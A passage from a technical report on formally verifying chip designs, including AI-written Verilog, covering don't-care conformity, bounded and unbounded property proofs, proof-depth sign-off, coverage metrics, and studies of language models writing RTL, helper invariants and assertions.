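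*TuRTLe* (2025) reports that six reference solutions in *VerilogEval*, a widely used set of test problems for language models, fail synthesis because the tool Yosys infers a latch.

A `case` statement that lists every combination of 0 and 1 creates no latch on the chip, even without a `default`, but in simulation its output may keep an old value when an input is X. Turpin shows this with a two-input AND function. When one input is 0 and the other is X, the netlist correctly gives 0, while the RTL simulation keeps its previous output of 1.

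Designers can also give the synthesis tool too much freedom through special comments, such as one stating that no two lines of a `case` ever match at once. Arm used such a comment in a block that chose a transfer size. If two selection bits were both 1, the simulation used the first matching line and gave 10, but the netlist merged two values into 11, which is not a legal size. A formal check that the size stays below 11 exposed the problem before the design shipped.

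### Conformity in one direction

The definition of equivalence given earlier requires two circuits to agree on every input. A reference with don't-cares needs a weaker relation. An implementation g conforms to a reference f when, for every input x,

f(x) = X or g(x) = f(x)

If g is itself RTL, it may contain an X only where f does.

Both the OR and the XOR version of `write` conform to the decoder above, but on the reserved opcode 11 the OR version writes a register and the XOR version doesn't. If the company ships the OR version and a newer synthesis tool later picks XOR, both chips pass the check, but software that came to depend on the first chip's behavior may fail on the second. A later section covers how an attacker can use this freedom to hide a hardware trojan.

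The relation also holds in only one direction. The OR version conforms to the decoder, but not the reverse, because the decoder leaves open a value that the OR version fixes.

If each design in a chain conforms to the one before it, the last conforms to the first, because each step can only remove allowed behaviors. The waterfall of intermediate designs described earlier is safe under this condition. The guarantee can fail if the checker treats X as a don't-care on both sides. Suppose a company's existing RTL computes `write` with XOR, so the reserved opcode, 11, writes nothing. An agent rewrites it as the `case` statement above, with its X, and the checker accepts the rewrite. The synthesis tool then builds the OR version, which the checker also accepts, and the chip now writes a register on opcode 11.

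Turpin warned about this setting in 2003, when it was the default in one of Arm's two checkers, and expected the vendor to change it. A company that accepts an agent's rewrites only if they pass an equivalence check has to make sure that the check always uses the old design as the reference and doesn't let the new one add don't-cares. For the same reason, grouping AI-written designs by pairwise proofs, which a later section covers, requires a relation that holds in both directions.

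### What the remedies cost

X-propagation simulation replaces an X with both 0 and 1, computes the result for each, and merges the results, according to Tech Design Forums' *X propagation*. For opcode 11, the decoder's two branches give 0 and 1, so `illegal` becomes X and a test can detect it. Synopsys's VCS simulator has a realistic mode, which keeps a definite value when both branches agree, and a pessimistic mode, which gives X even then, as *Challenges of VHDL X Propagation Simulations* explains. The pessimistic mode causes more false alarms, and both modes cover only the situations the tests reach.

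A cruder method is to run the ordinary tests twice, once with every X in the RTL replaced by 1 and once with every X replaced by 0. The run with 1 exposes the decoder bug. Engineers can likewise start all registers at 1, at 0 or at random values before the reset. The substitution has to happen inside the design. In *Removing COCOTB_RESOLVE_X*, ktbarrett (2024) criticizes an option in the test library cocotb for hiding errors throughout the design by converting each X to 0, 1 or a random value when the testbench read it.

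Formal tools can try both values of every X. In the stricter comparison mode that Turpin recommends, an equivalence checker also tries both values of each X in the reference, so it would reject both versions of `write`. This mode causes false alarms, since it would reject both versions even if opcode 11 could never reach the decoder. Engineers then need a property checker to prove that the X is unreachable. Arm removed more than 5,500 X's from one processor core, which cut a property-checking run that looked for unreachable code from a weekend to less than two hours.

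Even the strict mode misses some differences when a register stores an X. In one of Turpin's examples, a register holds a byte with six don't-care bits, and a `casex` statement, which lets X match anything, reads it one clock cycle later. The output is 1 in simulation, but 63 of the 64 ways to fill in the six bits give 0. The equivalence checker still reports the outputs as equivalent because it treats the register's contents as an input that can take any value. A property checker follows values through registers, so it can catch these differences. Another option is to compare two copies of the design over time, with the tool choosing the unspecified values separately in each. If the outputs ever differ, an unspecified value has reached them.

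Lint is fast and covers many modules. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) lists unintended latches, uninitialized registers and wrong reset values among the patterns lint can find. Most warnings in that work were not security vulnerabilities, so engineers had to examine each one in context. Resetting every register removes much of the problem but requires extra wiring. Turpin makes an exception for large registers that only hold data.

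The most direct remedy is to forbid reachable X's in the reference. For the decoder, this means deciding what opcode 11 does, which makes the circuit slightly larger if the designer chooses 0. Turpin considers the savings from don't-cares too small to justify the risk. He still recommends a `default` that assigns X if the lines above it cover every value that can occur. The X then gives the synthesis tool no meaningful choice and only helps to expose unknowns in simulation. He also prefers the conditional operator `?:` to `if` in combinational logic, because it gives X when the condition is unknown and the two branches differ. Sutherland disagrees because nested conditional operators are hard to read and easy to get wrong.

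A language can enforce some of these rules. *Arch* (2026) presents a hardware language designed for AI-written code. Its compiler rejects implicit latches, and an optional check stops at the first read of a register that has not been written.

### How often AI-written Verilog has these faults

No published study appears to have measured how often current models write RTL with missing resets, reachable don't-cares or unknowns that simulation hides. The closest figures are for an old model, GPT-3.5, which wrote both the instructions and the Verilog in the RTLCoder training dataset. *VeriLadder* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) found that 16.3 percent of the 14,385 RTLCoder designs that synthesized into actual logic had at least one warning that pointed to a likely hardware defect. The relevant warnings are listed below, and a design can have more than one.

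| Warning | Share of designs |
|---|---|
| Conflicting drivers on one wire | 7.1% |
| Wire used but never driven | 3.6% |
| Inferred latch | 3.1% |
| Bit selected outside the range | 2.5% |

These rates may be too low even for GPT-3.5, because the researchers had already removed designs that their checker could not prove equivalent to themselves. Another 11.8 percent of the full dataset synthesized to an empty circuit, and 42 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all the designs, had at least one undriven or undefined output. One of these was a delay circuit that used a clock but had no clock input.

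Studies of newer models report the same faults but not how often they occur. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) identifies missing resets and unintended latches as the main causes of failure in sequential designs, and reports that giving the models code templates addressed them. *HaVen* (2025) lists an ignored `default` among typical errors. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) categorizes failures from 32 models, but its categories cover faults that stop synthesis, which a company would notice anyway.

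The English specification can also leave behavior open, usually unintentionally. Rajabi and colleagues had a language model grade the instructions in the RTLCoder dataset, and 73 percent scored 3 or less out of 5 for completeness. One instruction asked for a circuit with inputs a, b, c and d that outputs 1 "when the input is a multiple of 3". The dataset's code added the four bits and tested the sum. Another model, given the instruction and the exact list of inputs and outputs, wrote code that treated the four bits as one number in all five attempts. For 1100, its code tested 12 instead of 2 and output 1 instead of 0.

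Rajabi and colleagues repaired such instructions by rewriting them until a second model, given only the new text, produced a circuit that a formal checker proved equivalent to the original. The share of designs that passed this test rose from 26.1 to 78.2 percent. Of the original designs that passed, 11.8 percent still had one of the warnings about likely defects.

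## Property checking, bounded proofs and capacity limits

For a new queue or arbiter without a reference design, engineers write properties, which are statements about its behavior over time that a tool tries to prove. About 80 percent of the projects that use properties write them as SystemVerilog assertions, according to the survey by Zheng and colleagues. The property below requires an arbiter to answer every request within four clock cycles.

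```systemverilog
property answered;
  @(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
    req |-> ##[1:4] ack;
endproperty

a_answered: assert property (answered);
```

- `property answered;` gives the property a name, and `endproperty` closes it.
- `@(posedge clk)` tells the tool to read the signals at every rising clock edge.
- `disable iff (rst)` drops any check still in progress when the reset signal is 1.
- `req |-> ##[1:4] ack` is the rule itself. The part before `|->` is the trigger, a tick on which `req` is 1. The part after it requires `ack` to be 1 on at least one of the next four ticks.
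- `assert property` tells the tool to prove the rule. With `assume` in its place, the tool would take the rule as true and ignore any input that breaks it. With `cover`, it would look for an example in which a described situation occurs.

The property allows behavior its author may not want. Two requests on consecutive ticks can share one `ack`, and a circuit that always holds `ack` at 1 passes. The next section covers such gaps.

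A property checker can return four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning for the arbiter |
|---|---|
| Proved | No request ever waits more than four ticks, however long the chip runs |
| Counterexample | The tool found an input sequence that leaves a request waiting too long |
| Proved to a bound of 40 | No violation occurs in the first 40 ticks after a reset, and later ticks are unchecked |
| Inconclusive | The tool ran out of time or memory |

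Engineers often count bounded proofs as inconclusive too. Singhal (2015), of the verification company Oski Technology, argues that they are still useful because they rule out any failure shorter than the bound. A "proved" verdict can be vacuous. If an assumption keeps `req` at 0, the trigger never occurs and every arbiter passes, so engineers also ask the tool to find a run in which a request arrives.

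### How the tools search

Bounded model checking makes one copy of the circuit's logic for each tick, as the transaction checks against C++ do, but it starts from the reset state and checks the property on every tick. With I for the starting state, T for the relation between one tick and the next, and P for the property, the solver receives

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

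An assignment that makes this formula true is a counterexample, and it includes the inputs for every tick. If none exists, the property holds through tick k for all inputs. For a property that spans several ticks, the tool first adds registers that record how long a request has waited. The formula grows by one copy of the circuit per tick, but the solver's run time can grow much faster.

IC3, also known as PDR and mentioned earlier for sequential equivalence checking, looks for an unbounded proof. Suppose the property says that the counter from 0 to 9 never holds 12. Ordinary induction fails because a counter holding 11 would go to 12. IC3 works back from 12 to 11, shows that neither value can occur within a few ticks of a reset, and then tries to exclude as many other values as possible with them. Along with 12, which is 1100 in binary, it can exclude every value whose top two bits are both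 1. Along with 11, or 1011, it can exclude every value whose highest and second-lowest bits are both 1. Only 0 to 9 remain, and no tick leads out of that range.

IC3 keeps a separate list of such facts for each number of clock cycles and moves a fact to the next list if it still holds after one more cycle. When two neighboring lists are the same, the facts in them hold forever and the proof is complete.

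*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small circuit that IC3 handles badly. The circuit adds three numbers in two different orders. One path stores a + b and c, the other stores a + c and b, and on the next clock tick each path adds its two stored numbers. The proof that the results match needs one fact, that the two stored pairs have the same sum. An engineer can write this in one line, but IC3 normally writes its facts in terms of individual bits, and the number of facts it needs grows exponentially with the bit width of the numbers.

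### A fault beyond the bound

The following code keeps track of how many items are in a queue with room for 256.

```verilog
reg [7:0] used;              // bug: 256 needs 9 bits
assign empty = (used == 0);
assign full  = (used == 256);
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst)                         used <= 0;
  else if (push && !pop && !full)  used <= used + 1;
  else if (pop && !push && !empty) used <= used - 1;
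```

An 8-bit register can hold values up to 255, so `full` is never 1. When the 256th item arrives, `used` wraps around to 0, the queue reports that it is empty, and the rest of the chip loses all 256 items. This property describes the correct behavior:

`push && !pop |=> !empty`

The symbol `|=>` means "on the next clock tick", so the property requires that the queue not be empty right after an item goes in and none comes out. The shortest violation takes 256 pushes in a row. A tool that stops at a bound of 40, or even 255, reports no failure.

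A tool would quickly reach tick 256 on these few lines. A complete queue also stores data, and engineers want to prove that items leave in the order they arrived. *FAVA*, a Stanford tutorial (Hsiao, Archer and Trippel, 2026), reports that Cadence's Jasper took five hours to reach a bound of 32 ticks for this property. The queue had only 16 entries of 8 bits, so 32 ticks is just enough to fill and empty it once.

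### Deciding that a bound is deep enough

Engineers try to work out the required proof depth, the number of clock cycles within which any bug in the design should appear. Kim, Park and colleagues at Samsung and Oski did this for two designs in *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs* (2014) and argued that a company could then sign off on bounded results.

One way to estimate the required depth is to list the rare situations that matter, such as a full queue or a counter at its maximum, and use `cover` to find the shortest run that reaches each one. For a correct version of the queue, the shortest run to `full` takes 256 ticks, so a bound of 40 is too small. For the faulty version, the tool reports that `full` can never occur, which exposes the bug without a deep search. *The Importance of Complete Signoff Methodology for Formal Verification* describes a case study in which this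 kind of analysis showed that the required bounds were higher than the team had considered sufficient.

The bound must also be long enough for a failure to appear after the design reaches the covered state. An engineer who covers `used == 255` instead of `full` gets a run of 255 ticks, but the queue fails one tick later, so a proof bounded at 255 ticks would miss the failure.

Some tools also report which parts of the code the proof exercised within the bound. *Bounded Proof Sign-off with Formal Coverage* recommends splitting up the assertion if the report is missing code that should have run. But a deep fault may not have its own line of code. The line that wraps `used` to 0 also runs on the first push, so a line coverage report would show it as covered after one tick. The required depth is therefore an engineer's estimate, and if it is too low, a bug can get through even though the tool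 made no error.

### State explosion

A circuit with n bits of storage has up to 2ⁿ states. A queue with 256 entries of 64 bits stores 16,384 bits, so the number of possible states of its storage has almost 5,000 digits. Solvers don't visit states one at a time, but a proof can still need too many separate facts for them to finish. Su and colleagues report 46 problems in the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition that no participating tool solved.

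Engineers reduce the problem in several ways, and each adds something that they must trust or prove.

They can split a proof into cases, as in the floating-point checks described earlier. A tool can rule out gaps between the cases by proving that at least one always applies.

Engineers can also replace a memory with a simpler model. A common model stores the contents of a single address, which the solver chooses at the start and keeps fixed, and returns arbitrary values for all other addresses. Because the solver could have chosen any address, the proof covers them all. The arbitrary values may cause false counterexamples but not a false proof, provided that the model allows everything the real memory can do. For example, if the model always returns data in two clock cycles but the real memory sometimes takes three, the proof doesn't cover the real chip.

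A similar technique works on counters. If the tool may start `used` at any value from 0 to 255, the faulty queue fails after one push. Kim and colleagues used abstraction models to reduce the required depth to one the tool could reach.

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a design into blocks and proves each block correct, assuming that its neighbors behave properly. For example, a proof that an arbiter answers within four clock cycles might assume that the queue behind it always makes room within two. The queue then needs its own proof that it does so. The two proofs can rely on each other, as long as each uses only what the other block did on earlier cycles. If either property ever failed, there would be a first cycle on which a failure occurred. Both properties would have held on all earlier cycles, so the failing block's proof would rule out that failure.

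An unproven assumption can hide a bug. If an engineer assumes that the sender never leaves more than 200 items in the faulty queue, the tool can return a full, unbounded proof despite the fault. In *The Process and Proof for Formal Sign-off*, Aggarwal recommends reviewing assumptions with the designer, checking them against the neighboring blocks, and running them as assertions in simulation, where an ordinary test may violate one.

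Hsiao and colleagues report that, with an expert's decomposition, Jasper fully proved the ordering property for a queue of 256 64-bit entries in 9.85 minutes. Without the decomposition, it had not completed the proof in five hours for a queue with 1/128 of the storage.

### Checking processors against the instruction set

Processors have an advantage over most new designs because the instruction set defines what each instruction must do. Arm's ISA-Formal method uses this definition as the property. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the method reconstructs the register values a programmer would see just before an instruction takes effect, using data from the pipeline. The method then applies the specification to those values and compares the result with the processor's. The solver also chooses the surrounding instructions,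 so a check of an addition includes cases where an earlier load has not yet delivered its data.

Arm applied the method to eight of its processors, from three-stage microcontrollers to designs that execute instructions out of order, and found bugs that would have been hard to find by simulation. Most of the checks were bounded, however. *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs* (Reid, 2016) explains that the team ran the tool in a mode that looks for bugs rather than invariants, and that this mode "cannot hope to prove absence of bugs". The team judged its progress partly by whether the rate of new bugs had leveled off.

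Arm generated the checks from its official specification. *Verifying against the official ARM specification* (Reid, 2016) reports that the work found bugs in the specification as well as in the processors. According to slides from ARM Research, Arm also tested the specification itself, with 11,000 programs and more than two billion instructions for one version of the architecture. The specification was therefore much better tested than a new C++ model would usually be, but the tests did not prove it correct.

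Formal tools later spread through Arm's Cortex-A projects. Nearly two-thirds of the bugs one team tracked were in the memory system, according to Tech Design Forum's *Arm Cortex-A processor team focuses on formal*. Formal checks caught some bugs that simulation missed because someone had accidentally turned off the tests that would have triggered them. On a later design, Arm analyzed proof depths and coverage for units across the processor, including instruction fetch and the memory system.

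Smaller processors allow stronger results. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) covers a small core with CHERI instructions, which attach limits to memory pointers. The project verified all the CHERI instructions the core implements and some properties about the core making progress. It found several bugs. The proofs were easier because the core sends memory requests in a simple, predictable order, while larger Arm processors guarantee less about that order.

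### Language models as a source of helper facts

When a proof stalls, an engineer can add helper properties, such as the equal sums in the example from Su and colleagues. The tool proves the helpers first and then uses them to prove the original property. In *AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by Synopsys, Nvidia and Google, the Google speaker says that engineers often skip this step because it takes manual effort and a deep understanding of the design. The proofs then remain bounded and could miss rare bugs.

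Nvidia tried language models on three properties that its tool had failed to prove in 10 to 12 hours. The helper counts below include only helpers that the tool accepted.

| Property | No helpers | Some helpers | More helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list built correctly | Bound of 35 after 12 hours | Bound of 44 after 2 hours, with 4 helpers | Full proof in about 2 minutes, with 26 helpers |
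| Second property | Bound of 30 after 10 hours | Bound of 35 after 4 hours, with 4 helpers | Bound of 40 after 4 hours, with 18 helpers |
| Third property | Bound of 37 after 12 hours | Bound of 38 after 4 hours, with 5 helpers | Bound of 47 after 4 hours, with 26 helpers |

The model had proposed 50 helpers for the successful run, so about half were usable. The two minutes probably cover only the final proof, not writing and checking the candidates. The other two proofs gained about 10 ticks each, which may or may not be enough to reach the required depth.

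*CIll* describes a larger test on three small cores, using *riscv-formal*, an open-source set of checks for RISC-V processors. Su and colleagues first ran three existing proof engines for up to five hours on each of 222 checks, and 76 remained unsolved. ChatGPT-5.2 then tried to write helpers for those.

The system first searches for short executions that violate a proposed helper. If it finds none, it tries to prove the helper with IC3 and k-induction. If that fails, the model receives a state from which the proof breaks down, works out why the circuit can never reach it, and writes another helper. A run counts as a failure if the model changes the design or adds an assumption.

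| Core | Design | Unsolved checks | Solved with ChatGPT-5.2's helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | One stage | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | Several ticks per instruction | 38 | 38, one of them past the time limit |
| SERV | Computes one bit per tick | 33 | 0 |

A successful proof needed between 2 and 44 helpers and took from 14 minutes to about six hours. Most of that time was spent running the language model rather than the proof engines. Helpers for one instruction often worked for similar instructions once a person had matched the signal names, and most of these later proofs took 10 to 30 minutes.

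On SERV, the shortest run that exposes a wrong helper can be close to 100 ticks long, so the bounded search often misses the mistake and the model gets no useful feedback. The bound is misleading, as in the queue example, but here it only wastes time because the tool proves or discards every helper, as it does with candidate invariants in sequential checking. Using a language model to write helpers is therefore much safer than using it to write a harness or an assumption, where its mistakes can weaken the check.

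The PicoRV32 results also do not cover real multiplication and division. Su and colleagues proved those instructions after replacing the arithmetic with simple bitwise operations in both the core and the specification. These proofs therefore cover only how the processor fetches operands, waits and stores the result. All eight checks with real arithmetic timed out, so a company would need to prove the multiplier separately, for example with the algebraic tools described earlier.

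### Processors written by agents

Several groups had AI agents build whole processors in 2026. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), from the startup Verkor, describes an agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into a five-stage RISC-V core called VerCore in 12 hours, including a layout that runs at 1.48 GHz in a 7-nanometer process model made for research.

Krishna and colleagues describe the agent's output as "verified, tape-out ready", but the verification was simulation. The agent had to compare its design with Spike, a program that simulates the RISC-V instruction set. It wrote tests for each module, then ran test programs on both the design and Spike and compared register values and memory accesses. This exposed several bugs, including one in which the core failed to cancel an instruction it had already fetched after a jump, and the program wrote a wrong value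 to a register. The comparison covers only the instruction sequences in those programs, and Krishna and colleagues report no formal proof. VerCore looks simple enough that checking its basic instructions with *riscv-formal* should have been practical.

In May, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, presented four larger or faster designs from an updated agent. They also relied on tests:

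| Design | Tests |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 918,000 input vectors |
| AES encryption core | Standard test vectors and about 100,000 random ones |
| Addition of data inside a network switch | About 23,000 packets |
| Accelerator for language models | All 36 layers of one model, with a context of 64 tokens |

The adder's tests covered about one in 20 trillion of its possible input pairs. A comparison with a C++ model would have suited the adder, and property checking would have suited the switch.

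In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) supervised agents that turned a simple core into one that can start three instructions per clock cycle and execute them out of order. They compared every completed instruction in their tests with a Python model, and ran the designs on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can act as the circuit. Evaluating a design on the CoreMark benchmark took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA and 3.9 hours in simulation. They report no formal proofs.

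The long runs exposed a performance fault that short ones missed. One modified core was faster than its predecessor in a 10-iteration test but about 10 percent slower over 8,000 iterations. It ran faster until iteration 238, when a predictor told a load instruction to wait for older stores. The waiting prevented the event that would have corrected the predictor, so the core stayed slow. At this core's approximate speed, iteration 238 comes after some 40 million clock cycles, far beyond any bounded proof in this section. The core's results were all correct, so a check against the instruction set would have passed. A solver that chose its own instructions might have found the fault much sooner, but only with a property limiting how long a load may wait.

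The auto-arch-tournament project comes closest to gating. An agent proposes changes to a five-stage RISC-V core, and the project accepts a change only if it passes formal checks, according to AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip*. In under 10 hours, it accepted 10 of 73 proposals, which raised the CoreMark score by 92 percent. Ship or Skip's *Auto-Arch Tournament vs Evolver* reports that each proposal goes through 53 formal checks, then simulation and FPGA layout. Proposals also had to improve performance, so the 63 that failed were not necessarily incorrect. Formal checks like these often run only to a bound, in which case a fault like the one in the queue could still get through.

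*LACE* (2026) uses *riscv-formal* to check new instructions that language models add to a processor. Comparing the processor with a reference model would be less reliable, because a language model would have to extend the reference too and could make mistakes in it. The *riscv-formal* approach instead relies on the assertions that define each new instruction being correct. It may also need too much computation for high-performance processors, so an out-of-order core like Itoh and Kadomoto's would be much harder to verify than the small cores on which Su and colleagues succeeded.

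## Whether a set of properties is complete

The queue below has room for four items. A property checker can prove that it never overflows, yet it returns the wrong data.

```verilog
module queue (input clk, input rst, input push, input pop,
              input [7:0] din, output [7:0] dout,
              output empty, output full);
  reg [7:0] mem [0:3];
  reg [1:0] tail;
  reg [2:0] used;
  assign empty = (used == 0);
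  assign full  = (used == 4);
  wire   put   = push && !full;
  wire   take  = pop && !empty;
  assign dout  = mem[tail - 2'd1];  // bug: needs tail - used[1:0]
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) begin
      tail <= 0;
      used <= 0;
    end else begin
      if (put) begin
        mem[tail] <= din;
        tail <= tail + 1;
      end
      used <= used + put - take;
    end
endmodule
```

The register `used` counts the items, and `tail` holds the address where the next one will go. The oldest item is `used` places behind `tail`, but the code reads one place behind, where the newest item is. If 5 goes in and then 7, both pops return 7 and the 5 never comes out.

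An engineer worried about overflow might write these three properties, shown without their clock and reset clauses:

- `bound`: `used <= 4`
- `not_empty`: `push && !pop |=> !empty`
- `not_full`: `pop && !push |=> !full`

All three hold for every input sequence, however long. None of them mentions `dout`, so they would hold whatever data the queue returned.

### What completeness means

A property set is complete if it leaves the outputs no freedom. Write P(x, y) for "the input sequence x and the output sequence y satisfy every property". The set is complete when

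P(x, y) ∧ P(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′ for all x, y and y′

apart from outputs that the specification deliberately leaves open, such as `dout` while the queue is empty. Any two designs that satisfy a complete set are therefore equivalent.

*Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties* (2020) defines completeness relative to a particular combinational circuit. With F as the circuit's formula, X its inputs, Z its outputs and Y its internal wires, the properties are complete if

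P₁(X, Z) ∧ … ∧ Pₖ(X, Z) ⇒ ∃Y F(X, Y, Z)

A set of properties is complete if it allows only the input-output combinations that the circuit produces. Checking this is hard because a tool has to eliminate the internal wires from the circuit's formula. A complete set also describes any bugs in the circuit, so somebody still has to compare it with what the designers wanted.

With equivalence checking, engineers must ask whether the reference design, rather than a set of properties, describes everything they want. The reference fixes every output, but it may be wrong, like the mistyped counter described earlier. If a block has worked in earlier chips, that gives some evidence that its reference is right, but a new block has no such history.

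*On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification* also lists accurate assumptions about the inputs and a finished analysis as conditions for complete verification.

### Cone of influence and proof core

The measure that takes the least computation looks for parts of a design that cannot affect any property. A property's cone of influence is all the logic that can affect its signals. The cones of the three queue properties contain `push`, `pop` and `used`, but not `mem`, `tail` or `din`. A report of registers outside every cone would list the whole data path, which strongly suggests that nobody has checked the data.

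Feng, Chen and Muchandikar, in *Coverage Models for Formal Verification*, ran this analysis on an industrial design whose engineers considered its property set fairly complete. The set had 5,423 assertions, but 1,375 of the design's 7,607 registers (18 percent) were outside every assertion's cone of influence.

The engineer might respond by adding a property about the data:

- `first_out`: `push && empty |=> dout == $past(din)`

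Here `$past(din)` is the value of `din` one tick earlier, so an item that enters an empty queue must appear at the output on the next tick. Every register is now inside a cone. The faulty queue still passes, because when it holds a single item, the newest item is also the oldest.

Proof core coverage is stricter because it counts only the logic that the tool needed for the proof. For example, the property `!(empty && full)` has all the counting logic in its cone, but its proof needs only the fact that `used` cannot equal 0 and 4 at once. The counting could be wrong and the property would still hold. A proof core report exposes this gap, although different tools may find different cores for the same property. Feng and colleagues found that the analysis took too much computation to run on all their assertions, but it exposed gaps when they ran it on a few.

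On the faulty queue, proof core coverage does no better than cone-of-influence coverage. The proofs of the four properties use every register, including `mem` and `tail`, because the single-item case needs them. Proof core coverage identifies the logic a proof used, but it cannot detect that a property checks too little of that logic's behavior.

### Inserting faults

Mutation coverage tests the properties directly. A tool makes one small change to the design, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and checks the properties again. If none fails, no property covers the behavior that changed. The score is the share of changes that make at least one property fail, excluding changes that don't affect the outputs.

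This table shows the result for eight faults in the repaired queue, which reads from `tail - used[1:0]`.

| Inserted fault | `bound`, `not_empty`, `not_full` | With `first_out` added |
|---|---|---|
| `full` waits for 5 items | Detected | Detected |
| `empty` is 1 when one item remains | Detected | Detected |
| `put` ignores `full` | Detected | Detected |
| `used` does not fall after a pop | Detected | Detected |
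| Memory stores 0 instead of `din` | Missed | Detected |
| `tail` moves by 2 | Missed | Detected |
| Output reads from `tail + used` | Missed | Detected |
| Output reads from `tail - 1` | Missed | Missed |
| **Score** | **4 of 8** | **7 of 8** |

The undetected fault is the original bug. If the tool had not tried it, the score would have been seven out of seven, and the engineer would have had no warning. More generally, Zheng and colleagues point out that a mutation score depends on how well the inserted faults represent real ones, and that even a high score doesn't establish that the properties match the specification.

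Trying every possible fault is not practical either. Haedicke, Große and Drechsler (2012), in *A Guiding Coverage Metric for Formal Verification*, call the number of mutations the main problem with the method. *AssertGen* (2025), which tests an assertion generator, left its largest module out of the mutation experiment because the run would have taken an estimated 120 hours or more.

To catch the last fault, a property has to follow an item through the queue. The solver picks any accepted push, and helper registers store its value and count the items ahead of it. The property, `in_order`, requires the output to equal the stored value once no items are ahead of it. For the faulty queue, the solver can pick the 5 from the earlier example and find 7 at the output.

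### Properties that fix every output

Other methods search for gaps without inserting faults. *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (2007) describes a search for "forgotten cases", where the properties don't constrain an output at some point in time. The search doesn't need a design, and engineers can mark the cases they left open on purpose.

Shashank (2026) uses a similar search in *FCP*. It looks for two behaviors that satisfy all the properties, agree on everything up to some clock tick and on the inputs at that tick, and then differ in an output. For the queue, which now has five properties including `in_order`, such a search would find that `full` may be either 0 or 1 after three pushes, because a queue that holds only three items satisfies all five.

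The engineer could add the property `full == (used == 4)`, but `used` is an internal register. Unless another property constrains how `used` changes, a design can satisfy this one with a wrong count. Haedicke and colleagues show how this can make a completeness check misleading. Their example is a 16-bit memory element that can replace the top bit of the stored word with a parity bit computed from the other 15 bits. It has four behaviors: store nothing, store the plain word, store it with odd parity, or store it with even parity.

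Three properties describe the output, and an earlier completeness check found no gap. But the property for storing with parity only requires the top bit to equal an internal signal called `parity`, and no property specifies the value of `parity`. A circuit with the wrong parity would therefore pass. The metric that Haedicke and colleagues propose also requires coverage of the internal signals that properties mention. It gives the three properties 50 percent. Adding a property for odd parity raises the score to 75 percent, and adding one for even parity as well raises it to 100 percent.

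A score of 100 percent means only that the properties determine the output. If the engineer and the designer both confused odd with even, the proofs would succeed and the score would stay the same.

### Assumptions that hide a fault

The property `in_order` is false for the faulty queue, but one extra line makes it pass:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) push |-> empty);
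```

The tool now considers only runs in which items arrive when the queue is empty. In those runs the queue never holds more than one item, so the newest item is also the oldest, and the tool returns a full proof. An engineer might add this line because the designer mentioned that the sender waits for each item to leave. If the real sender doesn't wait, the chip returns wrong data.

This proof is not vacuous, because items do enter and leave the queue. Assuming `!push` would make it vacuous, because the trigger would never occur. VC Formal, the commercial checker used in the *HierSVA* experiments (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), would flag this, but the same check would not warn about the first assumption.

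A separate analysis can find such assumptions by listing the parts of the design that no allowed input can reach. For the queue, it would report that `full` is never 1. Feng and colleagues used this kind of analysis to find a line in a tool's setup file that assumed `enable_cnt == 0`, which stopped a counter from ever increasing. No other team had proved the assumption, and the simulation environment didn't check it. Feng and colleagues note that a manual review could easily have missed it.

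An assumption can also restrict the design instead of its surroundings. If an engineer assumes `!full`, the tool discards every run as soon as the fourth item arrives, even though filling up is part of the queue's own behavior. Shashank's tool detects this by searching for a reachable state in which no input satisfies the assumptions.

### Properties written by language models

If agents write a new block overnight but engineers must write every property for it, the engineers may become the bottleneck. Several groups have therefore tested whether language models can write the properties.

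Nie and colleagues built the largest of the recent tests from BaseJump STL, an open-source library of hardware modules used in several manufactured chips. Their benchmark has 342 modules, from single blocks to designs nested nine levels deep. Twelve models received each module's RTL and returned a file of assertions, which VC Formal then checked. When a module contained others, the tool assumed the inner modules' proven assertions, so each proof covered only one level.

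In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave six somewhat older models only an English specification, not the RTL. The 83 designs average nearly 2,900 lines. They used an equivalence checker to make sure that each inserted fault changed the design's behavior.

| Result | Nie and colleagues, average | Wu and colleagues, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Output that compiles | 67% of modules | 78% to 95% |
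| Assertions proved on the correct design | 82% | 38% to 73% |
| Cone of influence covered | Not reported | 37% to 66% |
| Proof core covered | 36% | 9% to 23% |
| Inserted faults detected | 70% | 5% to 12% |

In both tests, models were much better at writing properties that pass than properties that cover the design. Vacuous proofs explain little of this gap, since they made up 2.7 percent of assertions on average in Nie and colleagues' test, although one model reached 15 percent. Coverage also fell as designs grew. The proof core covered 76 percent of the logic in modules with no submodules, but only 6 percent in the two modules with eight levels of submodules.

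The two studies probably differ in fault detection largely because their models had access to different information. A model that reads the RTL can restate it as a property. For the faulty queue, it could write `dout == mem[tail - 2'd1]`. This property would raise mutation coverage because it detects any later change to that line, but it would also define the buggy behavior as correct.

Nie and colleagues tested for this copying with 28 faulty designs, 7 with real bugs from the library's history and 21 with bugs that another language model had inserted. They gave each model the faulty RTL, a correct English specification, and instructions to follow the specification. The tool then ran the assertions on both the faulty and the correct design. Of the 336 attempts, 211 produced assertions that could run on both.

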